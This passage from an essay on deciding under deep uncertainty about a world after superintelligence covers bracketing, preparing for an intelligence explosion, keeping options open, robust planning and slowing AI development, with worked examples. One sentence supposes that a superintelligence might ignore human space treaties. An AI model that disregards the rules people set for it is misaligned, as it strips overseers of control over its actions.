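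West gave a formula for the chance that more thinking would reverse a verdict. Let *v* be the amount by which one act is currently ahead, and *R* the average squared amount by which we expect further thought to change that lead. If we can't predict which way our estimate will move, the chance of a reversal is at most

1/(1 + *v*²/*R*).

If *v* is 10 and *R* is 25, this is 20 percent. If the estimate then stabilizes and *R* falls to 4, this falls to about 4 percent.

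A commenter, Pedro Afonso, replied that modern chess engines can judge unfamiliar positions because they have trained on huge numbers of games, and that they can fail spectacularly in positions unlike any in those games. People have no past singularities to learn from. West also limited his claim to what we can work out from the facts we have, and accepted that the resulting judgement may be quite bad. Someone in the Middle Ages could have thought about the distant future until nothing changed his mind, and still have failed to foresee the industrial revolution.

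### What people can do now

One way to avoid the problem, called bracketing, is to base decisions only on consequences we aren't clueless about. For example, we might support bed nets because they save children now, and ignore the distant future. This requires no knowledge of the world after a singularity, but ignoring that world entirely also means giving up on trying to improve it. Some versions of bracketing include it person by person, but then the problem returns. DiGiovanni points out that bed nets would probably be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

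Most people who write about the transition want to influence it. In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, such as who may claim resources in space and what legal standing digital minds should have. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought some of these decisions would come too early to leave to future AI, so people should start preparing now.

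Someone who prepares in this way needs to know roughly which problems will arise, but she doesn't need a full picture of the later world. She also has to assume that early decisions will still matter later, as they would if they locked in a set of values. Writing space treaties, for example, would achieve little if a superintelligence would ignore them.

Keeping options open seems to require less foresight. A government that doesn't know which rules for digital minds are best can make its first ones temporary, and people can build up money, skills and institutions useful for many purposes. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* gives the examples of learning how to live longer and how to acquire resources, which could help with many aims. Vinding argued that unawareness is even a reason to build up such capacities, because they would let people act on considerations that nobody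 has thought of yet.

DiGiovanni replied that any particular way of keeping options open will have large side effects, which could easily matter more than the flexibility gained. The strategy also assumes that the people who inherit the options will understand more than we do, use them well, and still be able to choose.

Planners can also look for a plan that does tolerably well in many scenarios, instead of the best plan for the most likely one. Suppose a government has a fixed budget for safety research and doesn't know when superintelligence will arrive. It could look for a way to spend the money that would do tolerably well whether superintelligence arrives early or late.

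| Plan | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All quick projects | 90 | 10 |
| All slow projects | 20 | 80 |
| Half of each | 55 | 45 |

If anything above 40 is tolerable, only the split budget is tolerable in both cases, and the government doesn't have to decide which case is more likely. But it must still value each result, at least roughly, which requires some knowledge of how much the research would improve the later world. The list of scenarios must also include the one that happens, or one similar enough. For example, if AI systems redo all the safety research within a week of arriving, all three plans may be worth almost nothing. DiGiovanni objects more generally that someone who uses such a rule of thumb for its consequences still needs a reason to think they will be good.

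The remaining option is to delay the decision by slowing AI development. Vinge hoped for a slow transition because he thought it would be much safer. One of the few developments he considered really deadly was a sudden take-off during an arms race, with each side taking growing risks in the final hours. Someone can favor slowing down for this reason without knowing what a good world with superintelligence would be like, but she has to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than what would happen otherwise and that the delay would make one less likely.

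The second belief depends largely on what competitors do. Suppose a careful company has a 70 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if it does and 20 percent if a careless rival does. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 13 percent. If the careful company delays, the risk if it is first falls to 8 percent, but its chance of being first also falls. If that chance drops to 60 percent, the overall risk is 12.8 percent, slightly lower than without the delay. If it drops to 55 percent, the overall risk rises to 13.4 percent. Estimating how far the chance would drop requires knowledge of the company's rivals today, not of the world after a singularity.
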